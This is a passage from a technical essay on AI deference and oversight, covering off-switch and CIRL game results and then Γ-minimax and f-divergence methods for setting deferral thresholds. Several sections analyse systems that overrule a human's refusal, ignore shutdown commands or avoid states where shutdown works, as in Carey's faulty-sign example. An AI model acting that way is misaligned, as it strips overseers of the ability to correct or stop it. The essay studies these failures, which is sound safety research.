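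With two systems, these effects can even reverse. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, modelled two robots that could each ask for supervision and were unsure whether their best choices depended on each other. Under some beliefs, a robot became more willing to ask as the human became less rational.

### When the system can overrule a refusal

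An assistant that asks Alice does not necessarily have to obey her. Suppose it may hear her answer and then decide for itself. With the optimistic forecast and a 5 percent error rate, it expects her to refuse 14 times in 100. In 4.5 of those cases she has refused by mistake a booking worth 45 on average, and in 9.5 she has rightly refused one worth −5. After a refusal, the assistant therefore values the booking at

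(4.5 · 45 − 9.5 · 5) / 14 ≈ 11,

and books anyway. If the true range is −40 to 60, she refuses 41 times in 100, 3 times by mistake and 38 times rightly, and the booking is worth

(3 · 30 − 38 · 20) / 41 ≈ −16.

Neth uses this possibility to separate learning from deferring. Free information still has no negative value for such an assistant, but a promise to obey the answer can. (Neth's other argument concerns systems that avoid information altogether.)

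A system with good grounds for thinking a human mistaken arguably should not always defer, and Neth accepts this for a system with a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people from a badly specified utility function, and the prior over utilities is presumably just as hard to specify. In the example, the assistant reasons soundly from its forecast, so it cannot tell from the calculation that the forecast is wrong.

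### Preferences missing from the model

Alice's answers could correct the hotel assistant's forecast if the assistant gave both ranges some probability. If it is certain of the optimistic range, it gives zero probability to utilities below −10, and no number of refusals will change that. A model that leaves out something people care about has the same problem.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot assumes that the human values each action by a weighted sum of the action's features, estimates the weights from the orders, and takes the action that looks best under its estimate. If its model is correct and it uses the average weights under its updated beliefs, it does at least as well in expectation as a robot that follows every order. If the human is also not perfectly rational, it does strictly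 better, but it has to disobey sometimes to do so.

A missing feature can make the robot disobey good orders. Suppose the robot describes three hotels by a single feature, comfort, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. The third hotel is best if comfort has positive weight and the first is best if it has negative weight, so no nonzero weight makes the middle one best. A person who orders the middle hotel because it is next to a hospital will appear to the robot to be making a mistake, however often she repeats the order. Milli and colleagues found that robots with missing features obeyed less than they should, while robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still did better than blindly obedient robots.

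Milli and colleagues also found that a robot using the maximum-likelihood weights, those under which the observed orders are most probable, takes the same actions even if it misjudges how rational the human is. Their model represents human irrationality as noise, and the probability of an order depends only on the weights divided by the noise level, so assuming twice the noise doubles the estimated weights and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. The optimal robot lacks this protection because its prior fixes the scale of the weights. Milli and colleagues concluded that, while models remain imperfect, designers should choose approximations that err towards obedience.

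*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where the system's error makes the off switch ineffective. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), the broader framework behind the off-switch game, a system learns a human's goals while helping to achieve them. The human in Carey's example is one of two equally likely types. A risky action is worth 2 to the first type and −50 to the second, and a safe action is worth 1 to both. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the system calculates 54 instead of −50. It then prefers the risky action for both types and takes it whatever the human orders. The error occurs with the second type in 5 percent of all cases, and the human then loses 50, which averages to a loss of 2.5 per game. No other outcome is worth more than 2, so the human's expected result can't be positive, whatever orders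 they give.

Adding a shutdown command does not help. The faulty system values continuing at 2 or 54 and shutting down at 0, so it treats the command as one of the human's occasional mistakes. This is an error of support, since the system assigns zero probability to shutting down being right.

If the designers hard-code obedience to the command, the human can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the system disobeys. This is worth 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. But the faulty system will avoid the state in which the command works if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes the working systems shut down too, which brings the value to zero. Compensating it for exactly the utility it gives up works if avoiding the command slightly lowers its utility, but fails if avoidance slightly raises it. Carey therefore argued for safety guarantees that rest on one small, verified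 component rather than on a correct prior and utility function.

### Repeated decisions, costly questions and private information

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) changes three other assumptions of the game. If the game lasts 100 rounds and the human orders a shutdown in the first, a system that maximizes expected utility will stay on, because it has 99 rounds left in which to propose something better. Giving the human a separate "wait" response removes this incentive to ignore the order. If the human must evaluate long plans, mistakes become more common and the system has more reason to ignore a shutdown order. Asking about one small step at a time makes each question easier, but the human must answer many more of them, which increases the total burden.

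The loss from asking a question interacts with the forecast in the same way as human error does. In the hotel example, an assistant that believes Alice never errs will accept a loss of up to 8 to ask her under the correct forecast, but only 0.5 under the optimistic one.

Freedman and Gleave were fairly hopeful about how these systems would fail. In most of their cases, the disobedient system paused or looked for more information instead of carrying out the rejected action. However, their examples do not include a misspecified model, and Carey's faulty system does carry out the action. A commenter on the post argued that misspecification was the deeper problem, since a system that knew exactly how a human errs could mostly correct for those errors. The commenter also doubted that people can safely judge small steps, because a person who approves data bit by bit may have no idea what the data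 will do.

Even with a rational human, free questions and a correct forecast, a system may have reason not to defer. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed this for cases where the system and the human each know something the other does not. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the system knows whether its code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally probable:

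| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the system always asks, a user on version 1.0 faces an average payoff of −1 and refuses, while a user on version 2.0 faces an average of 2 and agrees, so the expected value is 1. The system does better if it runs legacy code at once, for an average of 1, and asks only about modern code. Users can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, so those on version 1.0 refuse and those on 2.0 agree, for an average of 2.5. This raises the overall expected value to 1.75.

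Garber and colleagues proved that always deferring is optimal if the system's information adds nothing to the human's. When each has information the other lacks, giving the human more information can reduce deferral. In a variant of the game with three versions, telling the user the full version number instead of its first digit raised the best expected value from 1 to 4/3, but the system then ran one type of code without asking.

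The optimal policies assume that both players share a correct forecast. In the two-version game, the system runs legacy code without asking in half of all cases, and the code fails on version 2.0, so the unreviewed failure rate is 25 percent even when the forecast is right. The policy is still optimal because the payoff for such a failure is only −1. If only a tenth of computers still ran version 1.0, the failure rate would be 45 percent and running legacy code would have an average payoff of 0.1 · 3 − 0.9 · 1 = −0.6, so the system should not run it at all.

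### Guarantees for the decision to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives conditions under which a system's preference for acting alone cannot harm the human. At each step, the system chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action only if the system asks and the human oversees.

The main theorem has two conditions. First, the interaction must be a Markov potential game, meaning that whenever either player changes policy, that player's expected value changes by exactly as much as a single shared function. Second, the part of the human's value not captured by that function must not fall when the system asks less. Under these conditions, if switching from asking to acting raises the system's value, it raises the shared function by the same amount, so the human's value cannot fall. The simplest way to meet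 both conditions is to give the two players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, questions and oversight.

The guarantee allows for some difference between the players' rewards. If each player's reward differs from a common reward by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the human loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the system stops asking at one state. With γ = 0.99, this is 400κ. If κ is 0.1, the penalty for one question in the first experiment, the bound is 40, close to the penalty of 50 for one unsafe action. The theorem also concerns actual values, so it does not cover a system that acts because it underestimates a danger.

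In that experiment, a simulated agent learned a route across a grid before Overman and Bayati added lava in three places, which made its forecast wrong. They kept the agent's policy unchanged and trained an oversight layer to decide when to ask. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 training rounds, with an intervention rate of 28.2 percent. The layer trained on the grid with the lava, so it corrected the agent's outdated forecast, but the experiment did not test it with an outdated forecast of its own. In a second experiment, two language models played the system and the human on tasks such as granting guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks from the same benchmark, the system asked at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones.

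*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) adds private information on both sides. In its example, a warehouse robot can tell whether a shelf is about to collapse but does not know how much its supervisor minds an accident. For a supervisor who minds, the robot's proposed grasp is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not. The supervisor puts the probability of an unsound shelf at 0.30, and so calculates the grasp's expected value as 0.7 · 430 − 0.3 · 840 = 49. Asking a question reduces the payoff by 100.

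If the supervisor understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the supervisor will infer the danger from the question and stop the grasp. The robot should then ask when b · 840 > 100, or b > about 0.12, where b is the probability that its supervisor minds. This condition does not depend on the supervisor's forecast of unsound shelves, so errors in that forecast do not affect the robot's decision, but a large error in b can. A robot that believes b is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 stays silent, and on each unsound shelf it gives up 0.5 · 840 − 100 = 320 on average.

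If the supervisor does not treat a question as a warning, they intervene only when the forecast probability of an unsound shelf exceeds 430/1,270, or about 0.34. At 0.30 the supervisor would let the grasp go ahead, so the robot has no reason to ask, and the stack falls. Tong showed that repeated rounds can correct the supervisor's belief, but in this example the correction usually comes from the first accident. The robot can also correct the belief by asking even when it expects the supervisor to ignore the question, if later rounds matter enough to justify the cost.

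In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) made the decision to ask independent of the forecast. The system maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no possible gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference. In the hotel example, with a weight of 1 on the task and utilities no larger than 90, Nayebi's conditions require a weight above 360 on deference. Asking scores +1 for deference and acting scores −1, a difference of more than 720 after weighting, so the optimistic assistant asks even though it expects to gain 1.55 by booking without asking.

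In a single round, this guarantee holds for any forecast of the stakes within the assumed limit, any division of information and any rate of human error. But it ensures only that the system asks. The proof that asking also benefits the human assumes that the human stops every action whose expected value is lower than that of shutting down. If the true range is −40 to 60, asking Alice is worse than booking once her error rate exceeds 31 percent, and worse than doing nothing once it exceeds 69 percent.

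The guarantee weakens when the system has to learn the five utilities from data. Nayebi proved that the probability of a violation is at most proportional to the learning and planning errors, but this bound uses the largest learning error over all possible histories. A small average error on training data does not limit that maximum, because deployment may include histories that the data did not cover.

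The result for several rounds has a stricter limit. Its proof requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the four safety weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. The smallest safety weight is less than a quarter of M, and one of the margins is smaller than that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below one ninth, so that each round counts for less than a ninth of the one before. The bound also guarantees almost nothing for tasks with many steps, because it multiplies the error by a factor that grows more than ninefold with every added round and exceeds 387 million after ten.

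Always asking also sends every case to a human, and few reviewers could handle that many. Where they can, whether it helps depends on which forecast is right. With a 5 percent error rate, always asking Alice lowers the expected payoff by 1.55 per booking if the optimistic range is correct, and raises it by 6.7 if the true range is −40 to 60. Always asking is therefore better on average if the probability of the lower range exceeds 1.55/8.25, or about 19 percent. A designer who cannot estimate that probability needs another way to choose.

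## Γ-minimax: guarding against a set of priors

A designer may be able to identify which forecasts deserve attention without knowing how probable each one is. Γ-minimax chooses the rule whose worst expected loss over that set of forecasts is smallest. In the hotel example with a 5 percent error rate, the lower range of utilities is the worse case for both choices. In that range, asking Alice has an expected utility of 16.7 and booking has 10, so the assistant asks. The designer doesn't have to estimate how probable that range is.

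Let θ stand for whatever the designer is unsure of, such as the failure rate in deployment. A prior π is a probability distribution over θ, and averaging over it gives a single forecast. If R(θ, d) is the expected loss of rule d when θ is the truth, the expected loss under the prior is

r(π, d) = Σ π(θ) · R(θ, d).

The Γ-minimax rule minimizes the largest value of r(π, d) over all priors π in a set Γ. It is the Bayes rule when Γ contains a single prior, and the ordinary minimax rule when Γ contains every prior, since one of those priors puts all its weight on the worst θ. Vidakovic's tutorial *Γ-Minimax* (2000) places the method between the Bayesian and minimax approaches.

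Abraham Wald developed minimax decision theory and published a book on it in 1950. Herbert Robbins proposed using a restricted set of priors in a 1951 paper on making many similar decisions together. I. J. Good lectured on Wald's theory to the Royal Statistical Society that September, and Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992) summarised and generalised it. According to Chamberlain's *Econometric Applications of Maxmin Expected Utility* (2000), Good argued that a minimax solution is reasonable provided that the set of priors contains only reasonable subjective distributions. Kudo's *On Partial Prior Information and the Property of Parametric Sufficiency* (1967) defined a standard of optimality for partial prior information, with the Bayes and minimax standards as its two extremes.

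### One decision under several criteria

Suppose a review incurs a loss of 1 and a failure a loss of 20, so Chow's threshold is 5 percent. The designers of the three-level system know only that the failure rate on middle cases is between 4 and 5.5 percent. The expected loss from acting on a middle case is then between 0.8 and 1.1.

| Choice for middle cases | Cost at 4% | Cost at 5.5% | Worst regret | Average cost, equal weights |
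|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Review | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Act two times in three | 0.867 | 1.067 | 0.067 | 0.967 |

The Γ-minimax choice is to review, because the worst-case loss is 1 from reviewing and 1.1 from acting. Randomizing between the two would not help, since any chance of acting raises the worst-case loss above 1. When the loss from reviewing is known, Γ-minimax is Chow's rule with the highest failure rate in the set in place of the estimate.

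Minimax regret compares each choice with the best one for the true failure rate. Acting is best at 4 percent, where reviewing has a regret of 0.2. At 5.5 percent reviewing is best, and the regret from acting is 0.1. Acting therefore has the smaller worst-case regret, and a designer who gives the two rates equal weight would also act. If the system may randomize and acts with probability q, its regret is 0.2 · (1 − q) at 4 percent and 0.1 · q at 5.5 percent. Worst-case regret is smallest when these are equal, at q = 2/3, where it is about 0.067.

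With a single prior, minimizing expected loss and minimizing expected regret always lead to the same rule, because regret is the loss minus the loss of an oracle that knows θ, and the oracle's loss does not depend on the rule. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that the oracle's expected loss depends on the prior, so subtracting it can change which prior is worst for a given rule.

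Each criterion has a consequence that some people find hard to accept. For minimax regret, suppose the vendor offers a warranty that adds 0.3 to the cost of acting but refunds 0.6 per case if the failure rate proves to be above 5 percent. Acting with the warranty costs 1.1 at a failure rate of 4 percent and 0.8 at 5.5 percent. This lowers the best possible cost at 5.5 percent from 1 to 0.8, so the worst regret is 0.3 for acting, with or without the warranty, and 0.2 for reviewing. Without randomization, minimax regret switches from acting to reviewing because of a warranty that the designer turns down.

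Under Γ-minimax, rejected options don't affect the choice, but hedging has value. The designer prefers reviewing to acting without the warranty. Now suppose the chosen option applies to only half the middle cases, and the system acts under warranty on the other half. Acting without the warranty on the first half then gives an overall cost of 0.95 per case at either failure rate, while reviewing that half gives a cost of up to 1.05. The designer now prefers acting to reviewing, because the uncertain costs of acting with and without the warranty offset each other. With a single prior, mixing both options with the same third one could never reverse a preference.

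Chamberlain's paper builds on axioms by Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) that make this difference precise. Under their key axiom, a person who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after both are mixed with the same option of known value. Together with the other axioms, this implies that the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. If the preference must also hold after mixing with options of uncertain value, the set contains only one distribution. Anyone who accepts the other axioms therefore has to decide whether hedging against an unknown probability has any value.

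### Choosing the set

For a single choice with no further data, the Γ-minimax decision depends only on the highest average failure rate that Γ allows, which makes the usual kinds of set easy to compare.

An ε-contamination set contains every prior of the form

(1 − ε) · π₀ + ε · q,

where π₀ is the designer's own prior and q is any distribution in some wide class. Suppose the average failure rate under π₀ is 4 percent. If q can be anything at all, including certain failure, the average can reach 4 + 96ε percent, so the system reviews once ε exceeds about 1 percent. If the designer can rule out failure rates above 12 percent, ε can be as large as 12.5 percent before the decision changes. The limits on q matter at least as much as ε, although ε is the number that gives the method its name.

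Designers can also state a few facts about the prior and include every prior consistent with them. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) defines Γ by a finite number of conditions on averages, which can bound a quantity's mean or the probability that it lies in an interval. If the designers fix the mean failure rate at 4.5 percent, acting has an expected loss of 0.9 under every prior in the set, and the system acts. If they instead state a 90 percent probability that the rate is at most 4.5 percent, and rule out rates above 12 percent, the mean can be as high as 0.9 · 4.5 + 0.1 · 12 = 5.25 percent, so the system chooses review.

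Bounds on probabilities are a natural way to express uncertainty about the shares of cases. Suppose middle cases make up between 10 and 30 percent of deployment and high cases between 2 and 10 percent, with failure rates as in the original forecast. If the system acts on low and middle cases and humans review the high ones, the worst mix is 30 percent middle, 2 percent high and 68 percent low. The unreviewed failure rate is then 0.30 · 4% + 0.68 · 0.5% = 1.54%, just over the 1.5 percent budget.

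A finite list of priors, perhaps one from each of several experts or models, is the simplest set to work with. Adding mixtures of these priors doesn't change the worst case, because a mixture's expected loss is a weighted average of the expected losses under the priors it combines.

Another kind of set suits a designer who has good data from one setting and little from another. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) uses a class of priors that fixes the distribution of one parameter, μ, but lets the conditional distribution of a second, μ\*, given μ, vary within known limits. Under the worst prior, μ\* always takes the value most harmful to the rule, given μ. For deferral, μ could be the failure rate on held-out cases and μ\* the rate in deployment. If the held-out rate averages 4 percent and the deployment rate can be up to 1.5 points higher, the worst-case average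 deployment rate is 5.5 percent and the system reviews.

### Least favourable priors and computation

Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, describe the problem as a game between an agent and a bookie. The bookie chooses a distribution from the set and the agent chooses a rule. At an equilibrium, neither can do better by changing their choice alone. For a prior π\* and a rule d\*, this means that

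r(π, d\*) ≤ r(π\*, d\*) ≤ r(π\*, d)

for every prior π in Γ and every rule d. This is the saddle-point condition. The left-hand inequality makes π\* the worst prior for d\*, and the right-hand one makes d\* a Bayes rule for π\*. The prior π\* is called least favourable, because even the best rule for it has a higher expected loss than the best rule for any other prior in Γ.

A designer can therefore find a Γ-minimax rule by looking for the least favourable prior, provided that an equilibrium exists. It does for a finite list of priors and their mixtures if losses are bounded and the system may randomize (strictly, the set of achievable losses must also be closed). Chamberlain gives an algorithm for this case:

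1. Give each prior on the list a weight, with the weights adding up to one.
2. Find the Bayes rule for the weighted mixture. If there are data, update the weights on what was observed and choose the action with the lowest expected loss.
3. Calculate the expected loss of this rule under each prior separately.
4. Move weight towards the priors under which the rule does badly, and repeat.
5. Stop when every prior with positive weight gives the rule the same expected loss, and no other prior on the list gives it a higher one.

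For any fixed rule, the expected loss is linear in the weights. The loss of the best rule is therefore a minimum of linear functions, which is concave, so the search cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. When the search stops, no other rule has a smaller worst loss than the Bayes rule for the final mixture. Any other rule's worst loss is at least its average loss over that mixture, which is at least the Bayes rule's average loss, and step 5 makes that average equal to the Bayes rule's worst loss.

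To see the algorithm at work, suppose the designers audit 100 middle cases before choosing, and want the smallest worst regret. Regret is linear in the prior too, so the same steps apply. The list has two members, certainty of a 4 percent failure rate and certainty of 5.5 percent. With equal weights, the Bayes rule is to act if the audit finds at most six failures. Its regret is 0.021 at 4 percent and 0.069 at 5.5 percent, so the higher rate needs more weight. At a weight of about 64.5 percent on the higher rate, acting and reviewing are equally good after exactly five failures. If the system acts 79 percent of the time in that event, always acts after fewer failures and always reviews after more, its regret is 0.049 at both rates and the search stops. Without the lottery, acting after up to five failures has a worst regret of 0.053. (Γ-minimax on expected loss would review whatever the audit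 found, because no audit result rules out the higher rate.)

The final check in step 5 matters because a least favourable prior can have several Bayes rules. In the version without an audit, the least favourable prior for regret puts one third of its weight on a failure rate of 4 percent and two thirds on 5.5 percent. The average rate is exactly 5 percent, so acting, reviewing and every lottery between them are Bayes rules. Only the lottery that acts two times in three has equal regret at both rates. Many estimation problems avoid this difficulty. *Adapting to Misspecification* (2023) computes minimax estimators in the same way, but under squared error the Bayes decision is the posterior mean, so the problems it considers need no randomization. A choice between acting and reviewing has no intermediate option, so lotteries appear more often.

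When Γ is too large to search, Chamberlain bounds the minimax value for all of Γ from both sides. The minimax value for a short list of priors taken from Γ is a lower bound, and the worst loss of any particular rule over all of Γ is an upper bound. If the two are close, the rule is close to the best possible. In Chamberlain's application, a model of data that follow the same individuals over time, the worst error of the standard maximum-likelihood estimator came fairly close to the lower bound. In the audit example, the bounds are equal because the computed rule's regret over the whole range from 4 to 5.5 percent is largest at the two ends, so a list of two priors was enough.

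### The guarantee inside and outside the set

Let V be the Γ-minimax rule's largest expected loss over the priors in Γ. If the true prior is in Γ, the rule's expected loss is at most V, and no other rule has a smaller maximum expected loss over Γ. The designers do not need to know which prior in Γ is true.

The ceiling applies to an average over θ, so the cost in one place can exceed it. Suppose the software runs in many hospitals, and the true prior is the distribution of failure rates across them. In the quantile set from before, 90 percent of hospitals have a rate of at most 4.5 percent and none exceeds 12. If the system acted on middle cases everywhere, the average cost would be at most 1.05 per case, but at a hospital with a 12 percent failure rate it would be 2.4. A designer who wants a guarantee for every hospital has to include in Γ, for each possible rate, the prior that puts all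 its probability on that rate. The method then becomes minimax over the whole range of rates.

If the true prior is outside Γ, regret can exceed the maximum calculated over Γ. Suppose the true failure rate on middle cases is 7 percent instead of 4 to 5.5. Acting then has an expected loss of 1.4, compared with 1 for reviewing, so its regret is 0.4, four times its maximum over Γ. Reviewing can exceed its maximum too. At a failure rate of 1 percent, acting has an expected loss of 0.2, so reviewing has a regret of 0.8, compared with a maximum of 0.2 over Γ.

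If the true prior is close to a member of Γ, the total variation bound still limits the expected loss to V plus the distance between them times the range of possible losses. The loss from acting ranges from 0 to 20, so a distance of 1 percentage point can add 0.2 per case, which equals the benefit of acting when the failure rate is 4 percent. A small probability of a very bad deployment can therefore cancel the benefit of acting, and designers are most likely to leave out that kind of event.

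### Pessimism and a compromise

A common criticism of Wald's minimax rule is that it gives too much weight to improbable values of θ. Restricting the priors to Γ is one response, but the same criticism applies within Γ. In the review-cost example, acting is better over two thirds of the range from 4 to 5.5 percent, but Γ-minimax still chooses review. If the true rate is 4 percent, reviewing each middle case costs 25 percent more than acting.

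Grünwald and Halpern reply that the minimax solution often coincides with the Bayes rule for a maximum-entropy prior, and that few people would call such a prior pessimistic, since it is the most spread-out one that fits the known facts. Their example is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car, and the host then opens a different door that doesn't hide it. The contestant doesn't know how the host chooses when he could open either of the other two doors. Always switching wins two times in three however the host chooses, so the minimax rule is to switch, which is also the usual answer.

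The least favourable prior for regret in the review-cost example is moderate in the same way, with an average failure rate exactly at the threshold. But this reply does little to defend Γ-minimax on expected loss. A review has a loss of 1 whatever the failure rate, so all the uncertainty counts against acting. Any prior with an average rate of at least 5 percent is least favourable, including one that puts all its probability on 5.5 percent. Some of these priors are moderate, but the decision is the same as if the designers had believed the worst.

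Critics also object that Γ has a sharp boundary. The system acts if the highest rate in the set is 4.9 percent and defers to human review if it is 5.1 percent, though no designer could defend so fine a distinction. Giving each distribution a degree of membership would make the boundary gradual, but the degrees would then act as weights and reduce the set to a single prior. Grünwald and Halpern answer that sharp boundaries are sometimes natural, for instance when an event is known to be impossible, but their answer seldom applies to failure rates.

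Restricted-risk Bayes rules, which Hodges and Lehmann proposed in 1952, give the designer's best guess more influence. The designer chooses a prior π₀ and a cap C, then picks the rule with the lowest expected loss under π₀ among those whose expected loss is at most C at every θ. Suppose π₀ gives equal weight to 4 and 5.5 percent. With a cap of 1 the system must always review, and with a cap of 1.1 it can always act. With a cap of 1.05 it acts half the time, and its expected loss under π₀ is 0.975.

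This compromise is closely related to ε-contamination. If q can be any distribution, the worst expected loss over the contamination set is

(1 − ε) · r(π₀, d) + ε · max R(θ, d),

where the maximum is over θ. Minimizing this sum trades average loss against worst loss at a fixed rate, while a cap fixes the worst loss directly. When randomization is allowed, a rule that is optimal under a cap also minimizes the sum for some value of ε. In the example that value is one third for every cap between 1 and 1.1. With less contamination the system always acts, and with more it always reviews.

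Data can lower the compromise's average loss and remove the need to toss a coin. With the audit of 100 cases and a cap of 1.05, the system can act if the audit finds at most four failures and review otherwise. This rule has a worst-case loss of 1.035 and an average loss of 0.955, compared with an average of 0.975 for the coin toss. If auditing a case adds as much loss as reviewing one, the lower average offsets the audit after about 5,000 middle cases.

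## f-divergence balls: guarding against reweighted cases

To draw up a Γ-minimax set, a designer has to say which forecasts belong in it. A ball needs only a central forecast, a measure of distance and a radius. As before, P(z) and Q(z) are the probabilities of a case and its outcome, z, in the forecast and in deployment. An f-divergence measures how far the ratios Q(z)/P(z) are from 1:

D(Q‖P) = Σ P(z) · f(Q(z)/P(z)),

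where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the definition to papers by Csiszár and by Ali and Silvey in the 1960s. Three choices of f are common:

| Divergence | f(t) | Written out |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler | t · log t | Σ Q(z) · log(Q(z)/P(z)) |
| Chi-square | (t − 1)² | Σ (Q(z) − P(z))² / P(z) |
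| Total variation | Half the distance from t to 1 | Half the sum of the distances between Q(z) and P(z) |

Every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler or chi-square ball is a reweighted version of the forecast. Middle cases can become twice as common and failures three times as common, but a case with a forecast probability of zero stays at zero.

### The worst case over a ball

The weight on z is w(z) = Q(z)/P(z). The worst expected loss is the largest value of Σ P(z) · w(z) · L(z) under two conditions. The probabilities under Q must sum to one, so Σ P(z) · w(z) = 1, and Q must lie in the ball, so Σ P(z) · f(w(z)) ≤ ρ.

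With millions of possible cases, there are millions of weights to choose. The dual form replaces them with two numbers. Take any η and any λ > 0. For weights that meet both conditions, η · (1 − Σ P(z) · w(z)) is zero and λ · (ρ − Σ P(z) · f(w(z))) is at least zero, so adding both terms to the expected loss cannot lower it. After rearranging, the expected loss is at most

η + λρ + Σ P(z) · [ w(z) · (L(z) − η) − λ · f(w(z)) ].

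Each bracket now contains only one weight. Let f\*(s) be the largest value of s·t − f(t) over all t ≥ 0. The bracket is then at most λ · f\*((L(z) − η)/λ), which gives

worst expected loss ≤ η + λρ + λ · Σ P(z) · f\*((L(z) − η)/λ).

The smallest value of the right-hand side over η and λ equals the worst expected loss, because the problem is convex and the forecast lies strictly inside the ball. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) uses this derivation and also recovers the worst-case weights from it. For Kullback-Leibler, f\*(s) = exp(s − 1), and solving for η leaves a search over λ alone:

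minimum over λ of λρ + λ · log Σ P(z) · exp(L(z)/λ).

For a KL ball, the worst-case weights are proportional to exp(L(z)/λ), so they grow exponentially with the loss. For a chi-square ball, they grow linearly. If none of these linear weights would be negative, the worst expected loss is the expected loss under the forecast plus √(ρ · V), where V is the variance of the loss under the forecast.

Because of the square root, even a small radius noticeably raises the worst-case failure rate. In the three-level example, where the forecast unreviewed failure rate is 1 percent, a chi-square radius of 0.0001 adds 0.1 percentage points. A radius of 0.0025 adds 0.5 points, which is all that is left in the budget.

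### Reducing the problem to two outcomes

For the unreviewed failure rate, only two outcomes matter: the system acts alone and fails, or it does not. Let p be the forecast failure rate and q the rate in deployment. Since f is convex, its average over a group of cases is at least its value at the group's average ratio. Merging cases into groups therefore never increases the divergence, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Every Q in the ball must then satisfy

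p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ρ.

The largest q that satisfies this is the exact worst case. Multiplying the probability of every failure by q/p and scaling all other probabilities down by the same factor gives a distribution in the ball that attains it.

When p = 1 percent and ρ = 0.1, the chi-square condition (q − p)² ≤ ρ · p · (1 − p) limits q to at most 0.01 + √(0.1 · 0.01 · 0.99), or 4.1 percent. For Kullback-Leibler, q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) reaches 0.1 when q is about 8 percent. For total variation, the worst case is 11 percent, as the simple bound implied.

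All three are far above the 1.5 percent budget. The rule that acts on low and middle cases stays within budget only up to a radius of 0.0011 for Kullback-Leibler, 0.0025 for chi-square and 0.005 for total variation. A radius is therefore meaningful only for a specified divergence.

### When only the shares can change

These worst cases make failures more common at every level of risk. As with the simple bound, the worst case is much milder if only the shares of low, middle and high cases can shift. With a total variation radius of 0.1, the most harmful shift first turns all the high cases, which humans review, into middle cases. This moves 5 points of probability and adds 5% · 4% = 0.2 points to the failure rate. Moving another 5 points from low to middle adds 5% · 3.5% = 0.175 points. The failure rate is then about 1.4 percent, which is within budget. With a radius of 0.3, it is 2.1 percent.

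The earlier shift to shares of 50, 40 and 10 percent gives a comparison with a known answer, a failure rate of 1.85 percent.

| | Kullback-Leibler | Chi-square | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst rate at radius 0.1, anything can change | 8.0% | 4.1% | 11% |
| Worst rate at radius 0.1, only shares change | 1.6% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Size of the earlier shift | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Worst rate at that size, anything can change | 13.2% | 8.6% | 31% |
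| Worst rate at that size, only shares change | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

When the radii are set to match the same shift, the three divergences give nearly the same answer for changes in the shares of cases. Deciding what can change matters much more than choosing a divergence.

### A conformal threshold that allows for shift

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, built the two-outcome calculation into conformal prediction. Their prediction sets aim to include the right label with probability 1 − α under every distribution in the ball:

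1. Give each held-out example a score that is high when the model considered the true label improbable.
2. Choose α, a divergence and a radius.
3. Find the coverage β under the forecast whose worst case over the ball is exactly 1 − α. A binary search is enough, because β depends only on the choices in step 2.
4. Set the threshold at the β quantile of the held-out scores.
5. For a new input, return every label that scores at or below the threshold.

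For 95 percent coverage and a chi-square radius of 0.1, β is about 98.7 percent. If the true divergence is within the radius, coverage falls short of the target by at most a term of order 1/n, where n is the number of held-out examples, and a slightly stricter level removes even that. If the divergence is larger, the guarantee weakens gradually. With a true divergence of 0.2, coverage would still be at least 93.5 percent, apart from the same small term. (The paper defines chi-square both with and without a factor of one half, and its closed formula fits the halved version. Under that convention a radius of 0.1 in the three-level example allows 5.4 percent rather than 4.1.)

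The same correction applies to deferral if the designer replaces the risk budget in conformal risk control with a stricter one, set so that the worst-case risk over the ball equals the real budget. With a Kullback-Leibler radius of only 0.001, the 1.5 percent budget shrinks to about 1.02 percent. The earlier sample of 1,000 cases gave 11/1,001, or 1.10 percent, for acting on low and middle cases. This exceeds the stricter budget, so the system would now defer the middle cases too. With a radius of 0.1, the stricter budget is about 7 failures per million. The system would need more than 140,000 held-out cases to act at all, and even then it could act only on cases among which the sample showed no failures.

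### Setting the radius

One way to set the radius starts from the size of the sample. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) gives the standard formula for n observations in m categories,

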